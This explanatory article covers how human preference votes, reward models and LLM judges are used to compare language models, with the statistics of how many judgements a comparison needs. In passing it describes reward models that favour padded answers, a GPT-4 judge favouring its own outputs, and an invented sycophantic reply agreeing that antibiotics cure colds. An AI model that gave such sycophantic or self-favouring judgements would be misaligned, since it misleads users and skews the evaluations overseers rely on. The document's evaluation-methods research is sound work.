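# Contrastive evaluation sets built from human preference judgements

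## Preference judgements and the two kinds of contrastive set

A contrastive evaluation set is a collection of paired AI responses designed to distinguish two behaviours with a small number of human judgements. Developers of language models rely on such judgements because many of the qualities they want in a response can't be tested automatically. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't determine whether a story is engaging. So developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The answers help train new models and determine rankings on public leaderboards.

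Human preference judgements are expensive, and many carry little information. Contrastive sets are meant to get more information for the same money. One kind consists of prompts that two models answer differently. The other pairs a response with an edited version that differs in a single respect.

### What a judgement records

A preference judgement is one person's answer to which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual argument for having raters compare responses instead of scoring them: a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two is more accurate.

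Votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) provide field evidence for this. Visitors to this public website type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models whose versions never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner fell in 2023, when votes were few, and showed no trend in 2024. People's idea of an acceptable answer changed, while their comparisons mostly stayed the same.

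Of those votes, 63.9% picked a winner, 19.0% were ties and 17.1% rated both answers bad, so more than a third favoured neither response. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw is poor evidence that two models are equally good. In three Arena datasets, where draws made up 30–40% of the votes, the closeness of two models' ratings barely predicted a draw. The question mattered more, with draws 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. For example, two competent models asked for the capital of Australia will both say Canberra, even if one model is better overall. Rating systems also predicted votes slightly better (by a relative 0.5–3.0%, depending on the system) when they ignored draws. The gain is small, but there should be none if draws were good evidence of equal ability.

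Averaging can also produce ties. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required each annotator to favour one response, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. They then averaged three scores and rounded the result. Some pairs scored zero because annotators had favoured different responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset with the same forced choice, 22% of the samples scored zero. Such a tie reflects disagreement between people, and a clearer contrast between the responses may not resolve it.

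### From judgements to scores

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of non-tied judgements that favour one model over another on a stated set of prompts. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B: 43 prefer A, 21 prefer B, 19 call it a tie and 17 reject both answers. A's win rate is 43/64, or about 67%, close to the stronger model's average in the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. This figure excludes the 36 people who favoured neither answer, although they did the same reading as everyone else. The preference margin, written δ, is the win rate's distance from one half, here about 0.17. The smaller the margin, the more judgements a comparison needs.

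With dozens of models, few pairs will have met often enough for a reliable win rate of their own. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, gets round this by giving each model a single score R and assuming that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of a win. On the scale that Arena borrows from chess,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Ties don't fit the formula, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes two ways of coping: give ties a weight of their own, or throw them out.

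*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Arena's ranking for 16–22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482. The 45-point gap gives the top model an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−45/400)), or about 56%, in decisive votes against the model in 29th place. Against the runner-up, 7 points behind, its expected win rate is about 51%. Margins this small are a large part of the reason for wanting more information from each vote.

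### Reward models and LLM judges

Human judgements are too slow and too costly to collect at every step of training, so developers use two kinds of stand-in. A reward model is a model trained on preference judgements to score responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe, which is Bradley–Terry again, with responses in the place of models. If the reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y), then

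$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training a reward model lowers the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over the human-labelled pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding five points to every response's score doesn't change it. The model therefore learns which responses are better than others, but doesn't directly learn whether any response is good.

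An LLM judge is a language model asked to say which of two responses is better, without scoring either one. Evaluators tally its verdicts into win rates, as they would with people's verdicts.

Reward models and LLM judges both need checking against human judgements, because their errors spread. If a reward model favours long answers, the language model trained on it will learn to pad, and a judge with the same bias will then rank the padded model higher on the leaderboard. GPT-4, the judge behind several datasets from 2023, tends to prefer its own responses, as Wang and colleagues note. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on pairs edited to bring out five such biases, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate should be lower on ordinary pairs, where these biases are harder to detect, because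 the test pairs were built to expose them.

### Why ordinary comparisons say so little

A standard preference dataset consists of judgements on answers sampled without regard to how informative the comparison would be. HelpSteer3-Preference is a careful recent example. Wang and colleagues drew prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and they discarded the pair if even those differed too much. They also excluded pairs whose judgements averaged zero from reward-model training. The result was 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Agreement is high in the finished dataset, partly because the filtering removed much of the disagreement. Raw judgements show more disagreement. *Diverging Preferences*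 (2024) classed about 39% of the pairs in a dataset with four annotations per pair as ones where annotators diverged.

This procedure does not ensure that the two answers differ in a way anyone wants to know about, and often they hardly differ at all. When a user is struggling with a loss, for example, some people want a chatbot to speak of faith and others want secular comfort. If every sampled answer is secular, votes cannot show that some people would prefer a religious one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred a chatbot's answers to express. They then sampled answers to the same everyday prompts from 21 models. On average across the models, only 15% of the sets of four sampled answers contained at least one that leaned towards traditional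 values. When the researchers instead told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a dataset can measure a preference only on features that vary between the two responses in a pair. They compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models answered independently, and their responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Zhang and colleagues built their dataset from deliberately varied answers, which differed in content. People voted on different features in the two datasets because the sampling methods produced different contrasts.

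The opposite problem is a pair that differs in too many ways at once. One answer might be longer, have headings, sound more cheerful and get a fact wrong, while the other does none of this. A vote between them reflects all these differences together. With enough votes, an analyst can look for patterns. Movva and colleagues did this for Arena and found that, after allowing for length, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals had one 31 points lower. The researchers stress that these are correlations. Heavily formatted answers may also come from better models. The problem is worse for a reward model, which has to infer from the votes alone which differences people cared about. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) calls the irrelevant differences spurious and argues that pairs with fewer of them give a clearer signal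 to learn from.

### Selected pairs and minimal pairs

The two complaints have different remedies, and the difference is easiest to see in a single prompt. A user writes, "Antibiotics cure colds, so which one should I take?" The premise is false, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Here are three invented responses.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Model A's own answer | Antibiotics will not cure your cold, so there is none you should take. Rest, drink plenty, and see a doctor if you are no better in ten days. |
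| Model B's own answer | Sorry you're feeling rotten! **Amoxicillin** is a common choice. Take it with food, finish the whole course, and tell your pharmacist about any allergies. |
| Model A's answer, edited to agree | Antibiotics will cure your cold, as you say, and most kinds will do. Rest, drink plenty, and see a doctor if you are no better in ten days. |

The first two rows make a selected pair, meaning two models' own answers to one prompt, chosen for judgement because they differ. An evaluator with a thousand prompts and money for a hundred judgements would want to rank this prompt near the top and the one about the capital of Australia near the bottom. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposed ordering prompts this way, and illustrated it with models that had to build a sentence from a few given words. For "kitchen, sit, table", one model put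 a man at a table in a kitchen and the other wrote "The kitchen sits at the table", so the comparison separates the models. For "jump, pool, swimsuit", both wrote something sensible, so a tie is likely.

Votes on selected pairs show which model is better, but not why. If most people prefer A's answer about antibiotics, they may be rewarding its accuracy, or they may dislike B's chirpy opening. Someone choosing between the two models often doesn't need to know the reason, but they do need to account for how the prompts were selected. A win rate on prompts where the models disagree is not a win rate on the target distribution, the mix of prompts about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. Most of that mix may be prompts on which the models agree, such as a question about the capital of Australia.

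The first and third rows are a minimal pair, meaning two responses written to differ in one stated respect and otherwise match. Both are 28 words long and plain in tone, and their second sentences are identical, so any preference between them must come from the edit. Votes on minimal pairs therefore show which feature people reward, and a reward model that scores the edited version higher is rewarding agreement with a false claim. These votes can't show which model is better, because no model in the comparison wrote the edited answer.

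Changing only "one respect" takes some care even here, because agreeing with this user means saying something false, so the edit changes both agreement and accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this in their illustration of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), where the question is about the benefits of exercise and the edited answer opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The edit adds flattery but keeps the true claim that exercise is good for you. Another way is to pair prompts instead of answers. One user asserts that antibiotics cure colds, another asks whether they do, and the evaluator looks at how the answers change.

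The idea is older than preference data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the makers of ten language datasets to make small changes to their test items that would usually change the correct answer, such as altering a few phrases to turn a hostile film review into an admiring one. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered items, which suggested that they had been relying on shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues advised against consulting any model while writing the edits, so that the test would not reflect one model's quirks. Selected pairs, by contrast, are chosen because of the quirks of two particular models.

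### Fresh votes and answer keys

Evaluators also use human labels in two ways that are easily confused. One is to measure the model that wrote the text. On Arena, people cast new votes on whatever the models produce, so a newly released model has no score until people have read its answers and voted on them.

In the other use, the labels serve as a fixed answer key, and reward models or LLM judges are scored by how often they match it. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition of this kind. Fifteen annotators compared pairs of answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and entrants had to predict their choices. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%; the best system averaged 57%. Separate criteria would suit the antibiotics pair, because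 B might well win on naturalness and lose on truthfulness.

The answer key for a contrastive set can come from correctness checks instead of preference votes. Malik and colleagues built most of RewardBench 2 from prompts with one acceptable answer and three bad ones. They identified the acceptable answer by checking correctness, sometimes manually and sometimes automatically, because they considered pairwise preferences too subjective a target. They also allowed for ties between correct answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both well above the score of any wrong answer.

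Unlike fresh votes, an answer key can be reused on every new reward model without more human labour. Minimal pairs suit this reuse because they test properties such as agreement or length, which don't depend on any particular model being in service. Selected pairs become outdated faster. Once model B has a successor, the vote between A and B gives no information about the new model's answer to the question about colds, though the old pair and its label can still be used to test a judge.

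## How many judgements a comparison needs

Arena's top model in November 2026 had an expected win rate of about 56% against the model in 29th place. An evaluator would need about 731 new judgements, not counting ties, to confirm a lead of that size, and about 66 if the win rate were 70%.

### From a margin to a sample size

Suppose n people each choose between an answer from model A and an answer from model B, each on a different prompt and with no ties. If the models are equally good, A's win rate will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 judgements. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good models (a significance level α of 0.05), so they attribute a result to more than luck only if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. In general, the threshold is z₁₋α/₂ standard deviations, where z_q is the value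 below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies.

Now suppose A really is better, with a true win rate of ½ + δ. The sample win rate scatters around ½ + δ instead, with almost the same standard deviation as long as δ is small. For the result to clear the threshold with probability 1 − β (the test's power), the true win rate must lie another z₁₋β standard deviations beyond it. So δ must equal (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)/(2√n), and solving for n gives

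$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

At 5% significance and 90% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 1.28, so the formula becomes n ≈ 2.63/δ². Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this version for planning human evaluations.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
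| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |

The top row roughly matches the gap between Arena's first and second models. Solving the formula for the win rate shows that 100 judgements can reliably detect only a win rate of about 66% or more. If the true win rate is 56%, 100 judgements will produce a significant result about one time in five. A null result from a study that small is therefore very weak evidence that two models are equal, and Lee argues that evaluators should report it as underpowered.

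The formula requires δ, which nobody knows beforehand. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, and gives an example in which a pilot of 50 has a win rate of 56%, so the formula gives a total of 731 judgements. But a pilot of 50 is very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70% for the win rate. A true win rate of 70% would require only 66 judgements, and the interval also includes 50%, where no number would be enough.

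Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, that about 50 judged news articles were enough to tell which of two models wrote the better summaries. They had people rank three models' summaries of 100 articles from each news source, drew a thousand random subsets of 50, and found that the same model came out ahead in the subsets as in the full hundred. This shows only that results from the subsets match results from the hundred articles they came from. For one of the sources, GPT-4 had a 79% win rate against each of the other two models. The formula gives about 31 judgements for that margin, so 50 was enough. The other two models split 54% to 46%, and a fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. For that margin, the formula gives about 1,640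 judgements.

### What one judgement is worth

Why does the margin enter as a square? A judgement for A is evidence that A is better, and its strength is the log of a ratio: how probable the judgement is if A's win rate is ½ + δ, over how probable it is if the models are equal. For a small δ that comes to about 2δ, so each judgement counts for little. Most of this evidence also cancels out, because a judgement for B counts about as much the other way, and A's share of the judgements exceeds B's by only 2δ. Each judgement is weak and the surplus is small, so the average evidence per judgement is proportional to δ². Exactly, it is

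$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)\log(1+2\delta) + \left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)\log(1-2\delta) \approx 2\delta^2$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lee shows that it is between 2δ² and 2.25δ² for margins δ up to 0.25. A judgement on a 70% comparison therefore gives about 11 times as much information as one on a 56% comparison, which is the ratio of 731 to 66.

Choosing prompts could reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose A's answer wins 70% of the time on one prompt in five, and the two answers are equally good on the other four. If people have to choose and pick at random on those four, A's overall win rate is 54%, and detecting its lead takes about 1,640 judgements. Using only the prompts where A is better takes 66, about 25 times fewer. If people may call a tie and always do so on the other four, choosing prompts saves only a factor of five, because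 the evaluator can discard the ties and needs about 330 judgements to collect 66 that aren't ties. Both figures assume that the evaluator knows which prompts to choose and that A's lead is concentrated in them. Lee proves that when a lead is spread evenly over prompts, no way of dividing the budget helps much.

A tie doesn't show which model is better, because it is just as likely when A is slightly better as when B is. If 63.9% of votes pick a winner, as on Arena, collecting 731 decisive judgements takes about 1,140 votes. Ties are also more common in close comparisons, which need the most judgements. Among the Arena model pairs that Lee studied, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. Tang and colleagues found that the closeness of two models' ratings barely predicts a draw, but both findings can be true, because a pattern in the averages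 of model pairs may be of little use for predicting a single vote.

Some evaluators count a tie as half a vote for each side. When Lee tried this on Arena data, the tenth-percentile margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105, so the formula gave a larger number of judgements. But half votes also vary less than whole ones, and after correcting the variance for this, the number of decisive judgements needed is the same as before.

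### A second vote on the same pair

The sample-size formula assumed a different prompt for every judgement. An evaluator could also show each pair of answers to several people. Say there are N judgements in all, with m people judging each pair. The variance of the win rate is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

where p is the true win rate and ρ is the correlation between two people's votes on the same pair. If nearly everyone prefers the accurate answer about antibiotics, a second vote on it mostly repeats the first. When the same holds on every prompt, ρ is close to one and second votes are almost worthless. If people are equally divided on every prompt, ρ is zero and a second vote is as good as a vote on a new pair. In between, it is worth (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) of a new one, or about 54% when ρ is 0.3. It is never worth more, at least for estimating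 a win rate.

A new pair made from two models' answers to a logged prompt costs little compared with a person's time, but a minimal pair costs more because someone has to write and check it. If preparing a pair costs as much as c votes, the cheapest design has about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) people judge each pair. With c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about seven people.

Votes can also be correlated across different pairs, for instance when a small group of people casts all of them and their shared tastes never average out. Lee calculated that a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent judgements, but 1,174 if every two judgements have a correlation of 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough. Lee looked for correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt and found a negligible effect, but more than 99.9% of the prompts for a given model pair had only one vote, so the check could hardly have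 detected any. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on datasets that record who gave each rating, allowing for differences between raters raised the p-values and therefore the budgets needed for a significant result.

The choice between more votes and more pairs also arises when the labels serve as an answer key. The common practice is to collect several labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that this is wasteful if the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, which are models that choose between two options, as a reward model does when it scores one response above another. Suppose each annotator gives the correct label with probability q, where "correct" means the label that most of the annotator population would give. Errors in the key shrink the better model's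 expected lead to 2q − 1 times its true size, which is 60% when q is 0.8. A majority of three annotators is then right 89.6% of the time and keeps 79% of the lead, 1.32 times as much as a single annotator. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The improvement from a majority of three never exceeds 1.5 for any q, so labelling more items is the better use of the money.

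That comparison gives the intuition for the full theorem, which covers any number of labels per item and holds once the budget is large enough. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and one label per item was always best. The exceptions they name include cases where the labelling errors favour the worse model, where unlabelled items are expensive (as handwritten minimal pairs are), and where the evaluator wants a model's exact accuracy and not just its rank.

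The theorem also assumes that the majority is right, so the advice changes when the disagreement itself matters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest budget that gives repeatable results while accounting for human disagreement. That budget almost always involved more than ten ratings per item. On every dataset they tested, the total was no more than 1,000 ratings for at least one metric.

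### Fixed answer keys and discordant items

Suppose an evaluator has 200 labelled pairs and wants to know which of two reward models, C and D, matches the human labels more often. On 160 pairs, the models are either both right or both wrong. The other 40 are discordant items, which only one model gets right. C is right on 27 of them and D on 13.

If the two models were equally accurate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would then be 0.038, so the result is significant at the 5% level. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The better-known form uses an approximation, (27 − 13)²/(27 + 13) = 4.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.027. Neither calculation uses the other 160 pairs, so deleting them or adding a thousand more like them would not change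 the p-value.

With two-way choices, the evaluator can find the discordant items before paying for any labels. C and D can score all 200 pairs unlabelled, and wherever they favour different responses, exactly one of them will match the human label. The test therefore needs only 40 labels, at a fifth of the original cost. Those labels also give the gap in accuracy, (27 − 13)/200, or 7 percentage points, but not the accuracy of either model. C and D might score 73.5% and 66.5%, or 93.5% and 86.5%, and the evaluator would need labels on the other 160 pairs to find out.

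Forty discordant items is still not many. If C's true share of them is 27 in 40, a fresh set of the same size would give a significant result only a little over half the time. C's margin on these items is 0.175, so the formula gives 86 discordant items for 90% power. At the same rate of disagreement, that takes about 430 pairs. Models that disagree less often need a larger set to yield as many discordant items.

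The same result follows from the variance of a paired difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. If two models answer the same n items, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_C - \bar s_D) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_C) + \mathrm{Var}(s_D) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_C, s_D)}{n}$$

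The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same items hard, and subtracting it removes the noise they share. Suppose C and D score 73.5% and 66.5%, with both right on 120 pairs and both wrong on 40. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.53. Ignoring the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.13, which shows no clear difference. Including the covariance lowers the p-value to about 0.025, close to the result of McNemar's test. In Miller's example, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third. Detecting a gap of three percentage points with 80% power then takes 969 items.

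Those 969 items have to be independent of one another, which is easy to overlook in a contrastive set. Miller measured the effect of dependence between items using DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Five edited versions of one answer may be related in the same way, and if so, counting them as five independent items will overstate the precision of the result.

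An LLM judge adds another source of noise because it may give different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise without more human labels. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs can't lower it below about 6.6, because the choice of items also adds noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise in language models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that the noise between runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap typically had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. No one has tested whether the gains would be as large with preference labels.

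### Margins on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Lee measured the margins in real comparisons for 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts. The table gives the margins and, in brackets, the number of judgements needed for 90% power.

| | Arena, 34 model pairs | MT-Bench, 15 model pairs |
|---|---|---|
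| Tenth-percentile margin | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| 25th-percentile margin | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Median margin | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
| Near-ties (margin of 0.10 or less) | 6 pairs (17.6%) | 3 pairs (20.0%) |
| Median margin among near-ties | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

Most of these comparisons were easy. The median margin of 0.321 is a win rate of 82%, which 26 judgements are enough to detect. Near-ties need more judgements, and they matter more now than their share of this table suggests. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to about 70 points on Arena's scale. In November 2026 the top 29 models were all within 45 points of each other, so every comparison among them was a near-tie.

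Lee also found near-ties in other fields, in 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons between image generators and in 27 of 66 pairs of models that write code. These shares are less reliable, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive judgements. With ten judgements, a model whose true win rate is 70% will get between four and six wins about a third of the time, and the comparison would then count as a near-tie.

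The table doesn't support Lee's claim that curated benchmarks "systematically induce larger margins" than open-ended voting. If the claim were true, choosing prompts carefully would make each judgement in a contrastive set more informative. But MT-Bench's margins are smaller than Arena's at all three percentiles, and its share of near-ties is slightly higher. The table doesn't establish the opposite either, because with so few model pairs the uncertainty is large. Lee's 95% intervals for the median margin are 0.216 to 0.371 on Arena and 0.181 to 0.403 on MT-Bench.

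Lee's evidence for the claim includes a comparison at equal budgets. In random subsamples of 50 judgements per model pair, the median distance of the win rate from one half was 3.87 standard errors on Arena and 6.56 on MT-Bench. But the Arena subsamples seem to cover many more model pairs than the 34 in the table. Lee lists 29,200 subsamples for Arena and 3,000 for MT-Bench; if each pair contributed 200, there were 146 Arena pairs and 15 MT-Bench pairs. The difference may therefore come entirely from which models were compared, not from the prompts. The MT-Bench figure is also puzzling, because a distance of 6.56 standard errors in 50 judgements implies a margin of about 0.34, well above the median of 0.285 in the table.

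For a fairer comparison, Lee used only the model pairs that appear in both sets of prompts. For each pair, Lee calculated the win rate on every prompt and its variance across prompts. The median variance was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and the median ratio within a pair was 1.49. Lee concludes that curated prompts reduce the noise between prompts by a factor of about 1.5, and that this is why margins on MT-Bench are larger.

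The trouble is that almost every Arena prompt has a single vote for a given model pair. The win rate on such a prompt can only be 0 or 1, so any disagreement between voters looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, and there Lee could separate the two, with 0.015 for variation within prompts. Adding that back gives about 0.081 for MT-Bench against 0.102 for Arena, a ratio nearer 1.3 than 1.5. (The sum is rough, because medians don't add exactly.)

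Even the smaller ratio doesn't explain the margins. With one vote per prompt, the variance is p(1 − p), which falls as the win rate p moves away from one half. A low variance therefore follows from a large margin and can't cause it. On that reading, the figures correspond to win rates of about 88% on Arena and 91% on MT-Bench, so MT-Bench's prompts may have widened the margin a little for these models. Testing whether the prompts were responsible would require several votes per prompt on both sets, for the same models and from similar groups of people.

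## What theory says about choosing prompts and correcting for the choice

An evaluator can choose the prompts on which people compare two models, but can't change how much the models differ. In the earlier example, where A's whole lead came from one prompt in five, judging only those prompts cut the number of judgements needed 25-fold. This assumed the evaluator already knew which prompts they were, and finding them takes judgements too. The win rate on the chosen prompts must also be corrected to estimate the win rate on the target distribution.

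### Dividing a budget between prompt types

Suppose prompts fall into types, such as coding, advice and fiction. Type i makes up a share wᵢ of the target distribution, and A's margin on it is δᵢ, which is negative if B is better. The evaluator allocates Nᵢ of N judgements to type i. Each judgement of that type provides about 2δᵢ² of information, so the total is about 2ΣNᵢδᵢ². Lee works out how to divide the N judgements when the aim is to find out whether the models differ on any type.

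If the margin is the same on every type, every division gives the same total, 2Nδ², and there is nothing to optimise. If the margins vary, the evaluator would like to favour the types with large ones, but doesn't know which they are. Lee therefore considers the worst case. Imagine an opponent who knows how the evaluator will divide the budget and then decides where the models differ, keeping the average squared margin S = Σwᵢδᵢ² fixed. The opponent's best move is to put the whole difference into the type that the evaluator has most neglected for its size, which leaves a total of

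$$2S \cdot \min_i \frac{N_i}{w_i}$$

Say fiction makes up 10% of prompts but gets only 10 of 500 judgements. If the models differ only on fiction, those 500 judgements carry no more information than 100 divided in proportion to the shares. The average of Nᵢ/wᵢ, weighted by the shares, is always N, so the smallest value can't exceed N, and it equals N only when every type gets judgements in proportion to its share. Proportional sampling is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning its worst case is better than that of any other division.

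Lee expresses this as a lower bound on errors. The chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real difference is, in the worst case, at least ½exp(−C·N·S) for some constant C, even if the evaluator adjusts the division as votes come in. Lee presents this as a result about leads spread thinly over many types, but the worst case in the proof is a lead concentrated in a single type. For an evenly spread lead, the simpler argument is enough. The theorem doesn't specify C, so it rules out savings beyond some constant factor without giving that factor, and even a twofold saving would be useful to an evaluator.

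Lee shows that two-stage screening does better when the lead is concentrated. The evaluator first collects a few judgements on every type, keeps the 10–30% of types with the largest apparent margins in either direction, and collects the remaining judgements on those. The final test uses only the second batch of judgements, because the evaluator used the first batch to choose the types and including it would exaggerate their margins. If screening works, the average squared margin among the kept types replaces S in the error bound.

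With five equally common types, a 70% win rate on one and 50% on the others, S is 0.008 overall and 0.04 on the type that matters. Each judgement there is worth five ordinary ones. (The 25-fold saving was larger because it was measured against a single pooled win rate, which ignores the type that each vote came from.)

The screening itself requires judgements, though. Lee recommends at least 10 log m judgements per type when there are m types. For five types that comes to 17 each, or 85 in all, and by a binomial calculation the right type would rank first only about 58% of the time. For 50 types the screening alone takes 2,000 judgements, more than most comparisons need in total.

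In Lee's simulations, screening did better than proportional sampling when the lead was concentrated and worse when it was diffuse. Screening often kept some of the wrong types but still captured more than its share of the total squared margin.

Lee then replayed the two plans on recorded votes. Arena prompts almost never repeat for a given model pair, so Lee grouped them into coarse types, for example by language, and found no average gain. This may be due to the grouping rather than to Arena itself, since the gap between two models could be large on coding but nearly the same in French and German. On MT-Bench, where each question could serve as its own type, screening raised the average chance of detecting a difference across 15 model pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, both only a little above the test's 5% significance level. Most pairs showed no improvement.

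### A test built on bets

In Lee's analysis, the evaluator learns about a prompt type only from votes. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator guess beforehand. Here π(x) is the chance that a person prefers A's answer on prompt x, and p(x) is the prompt's share of the target distribution. A's win rate on that distribution is μ = Σp(x)π(x). The test aims to find out whether μ is above or below one half, and it works like a pair of running bets.

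1. The evaluator opens two accounts with one unit in each. One always bets on A and the other on B.
2. The evaluator draws a prompt x with probability q(x), and one person compares the two answers. The probabilities may depend on all the votes so far.
3. A vote for A multiplies A's account by 2ν and B's account by 2(1 − ν), where ν lies between ½ and 1 and sets the size of the bet. A vote for B does the reverse. With ν = 0.75, the winning account grows by half and the losing account shrinks by half.
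4. The evaluator multiplies both accounts by p(x)/q(x). This is the importance weight, and it is below one for prompts that the evaluator draws more often than their share.
5. As soon as either account reaches 1/α, the evaluator stops and declares that account's model the better one. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 units.

On average, one round multiplies A's account by 1 + 4(ν − ½)(μ − ½). If A is the worse model, μ is below one half and the account shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts with one unit and can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the evaluator may check the accounts after every vote. Checking an ordinary significance test that often would push its error rate well above 5%.

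The importance weights cancel q, so the average doesn't contain it. Bad guesses about prompts can therefore slow the test down but can't raise its error rate. If the two models are exactly equal, either account might reach 20 by luck, and a threshold of 40 keeps the total risk at 5%.

The choice of q does affect speed. The expected logarithm of A's account grows fastest when

$$q_A(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\right)^{\pi(x)}$$

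so the evaluator should favour prompts that A is likely to win. B's account grows fastest on prompts that B is likely to win. Since the better model is unknown, the evaluator mixes the two rules in proportion to the money in each account, and adds a little plain sampling so that every prompt keeps some chance of selection. The size of the bet follows a running estimate of the leader's win rate.

### How much good guesses can save

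Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the case of two equally common prompts. People prefer A's answer 90% of the time on one and 60% of the time on the other, so μ is 0.75, and so is the best ν. The rule above draws the clearer prompt 58% of the time instead of 50%. The logarithm of A's account then grows by an average of

$$G = \log \sum_x p(x)\,(2\mu)^{\pi(x)}\,\bigl(2(1-\mu)\bigr)^{1-\pi(x)} = \log\frac{1.344+0.967}{2} \approx 0.144$$

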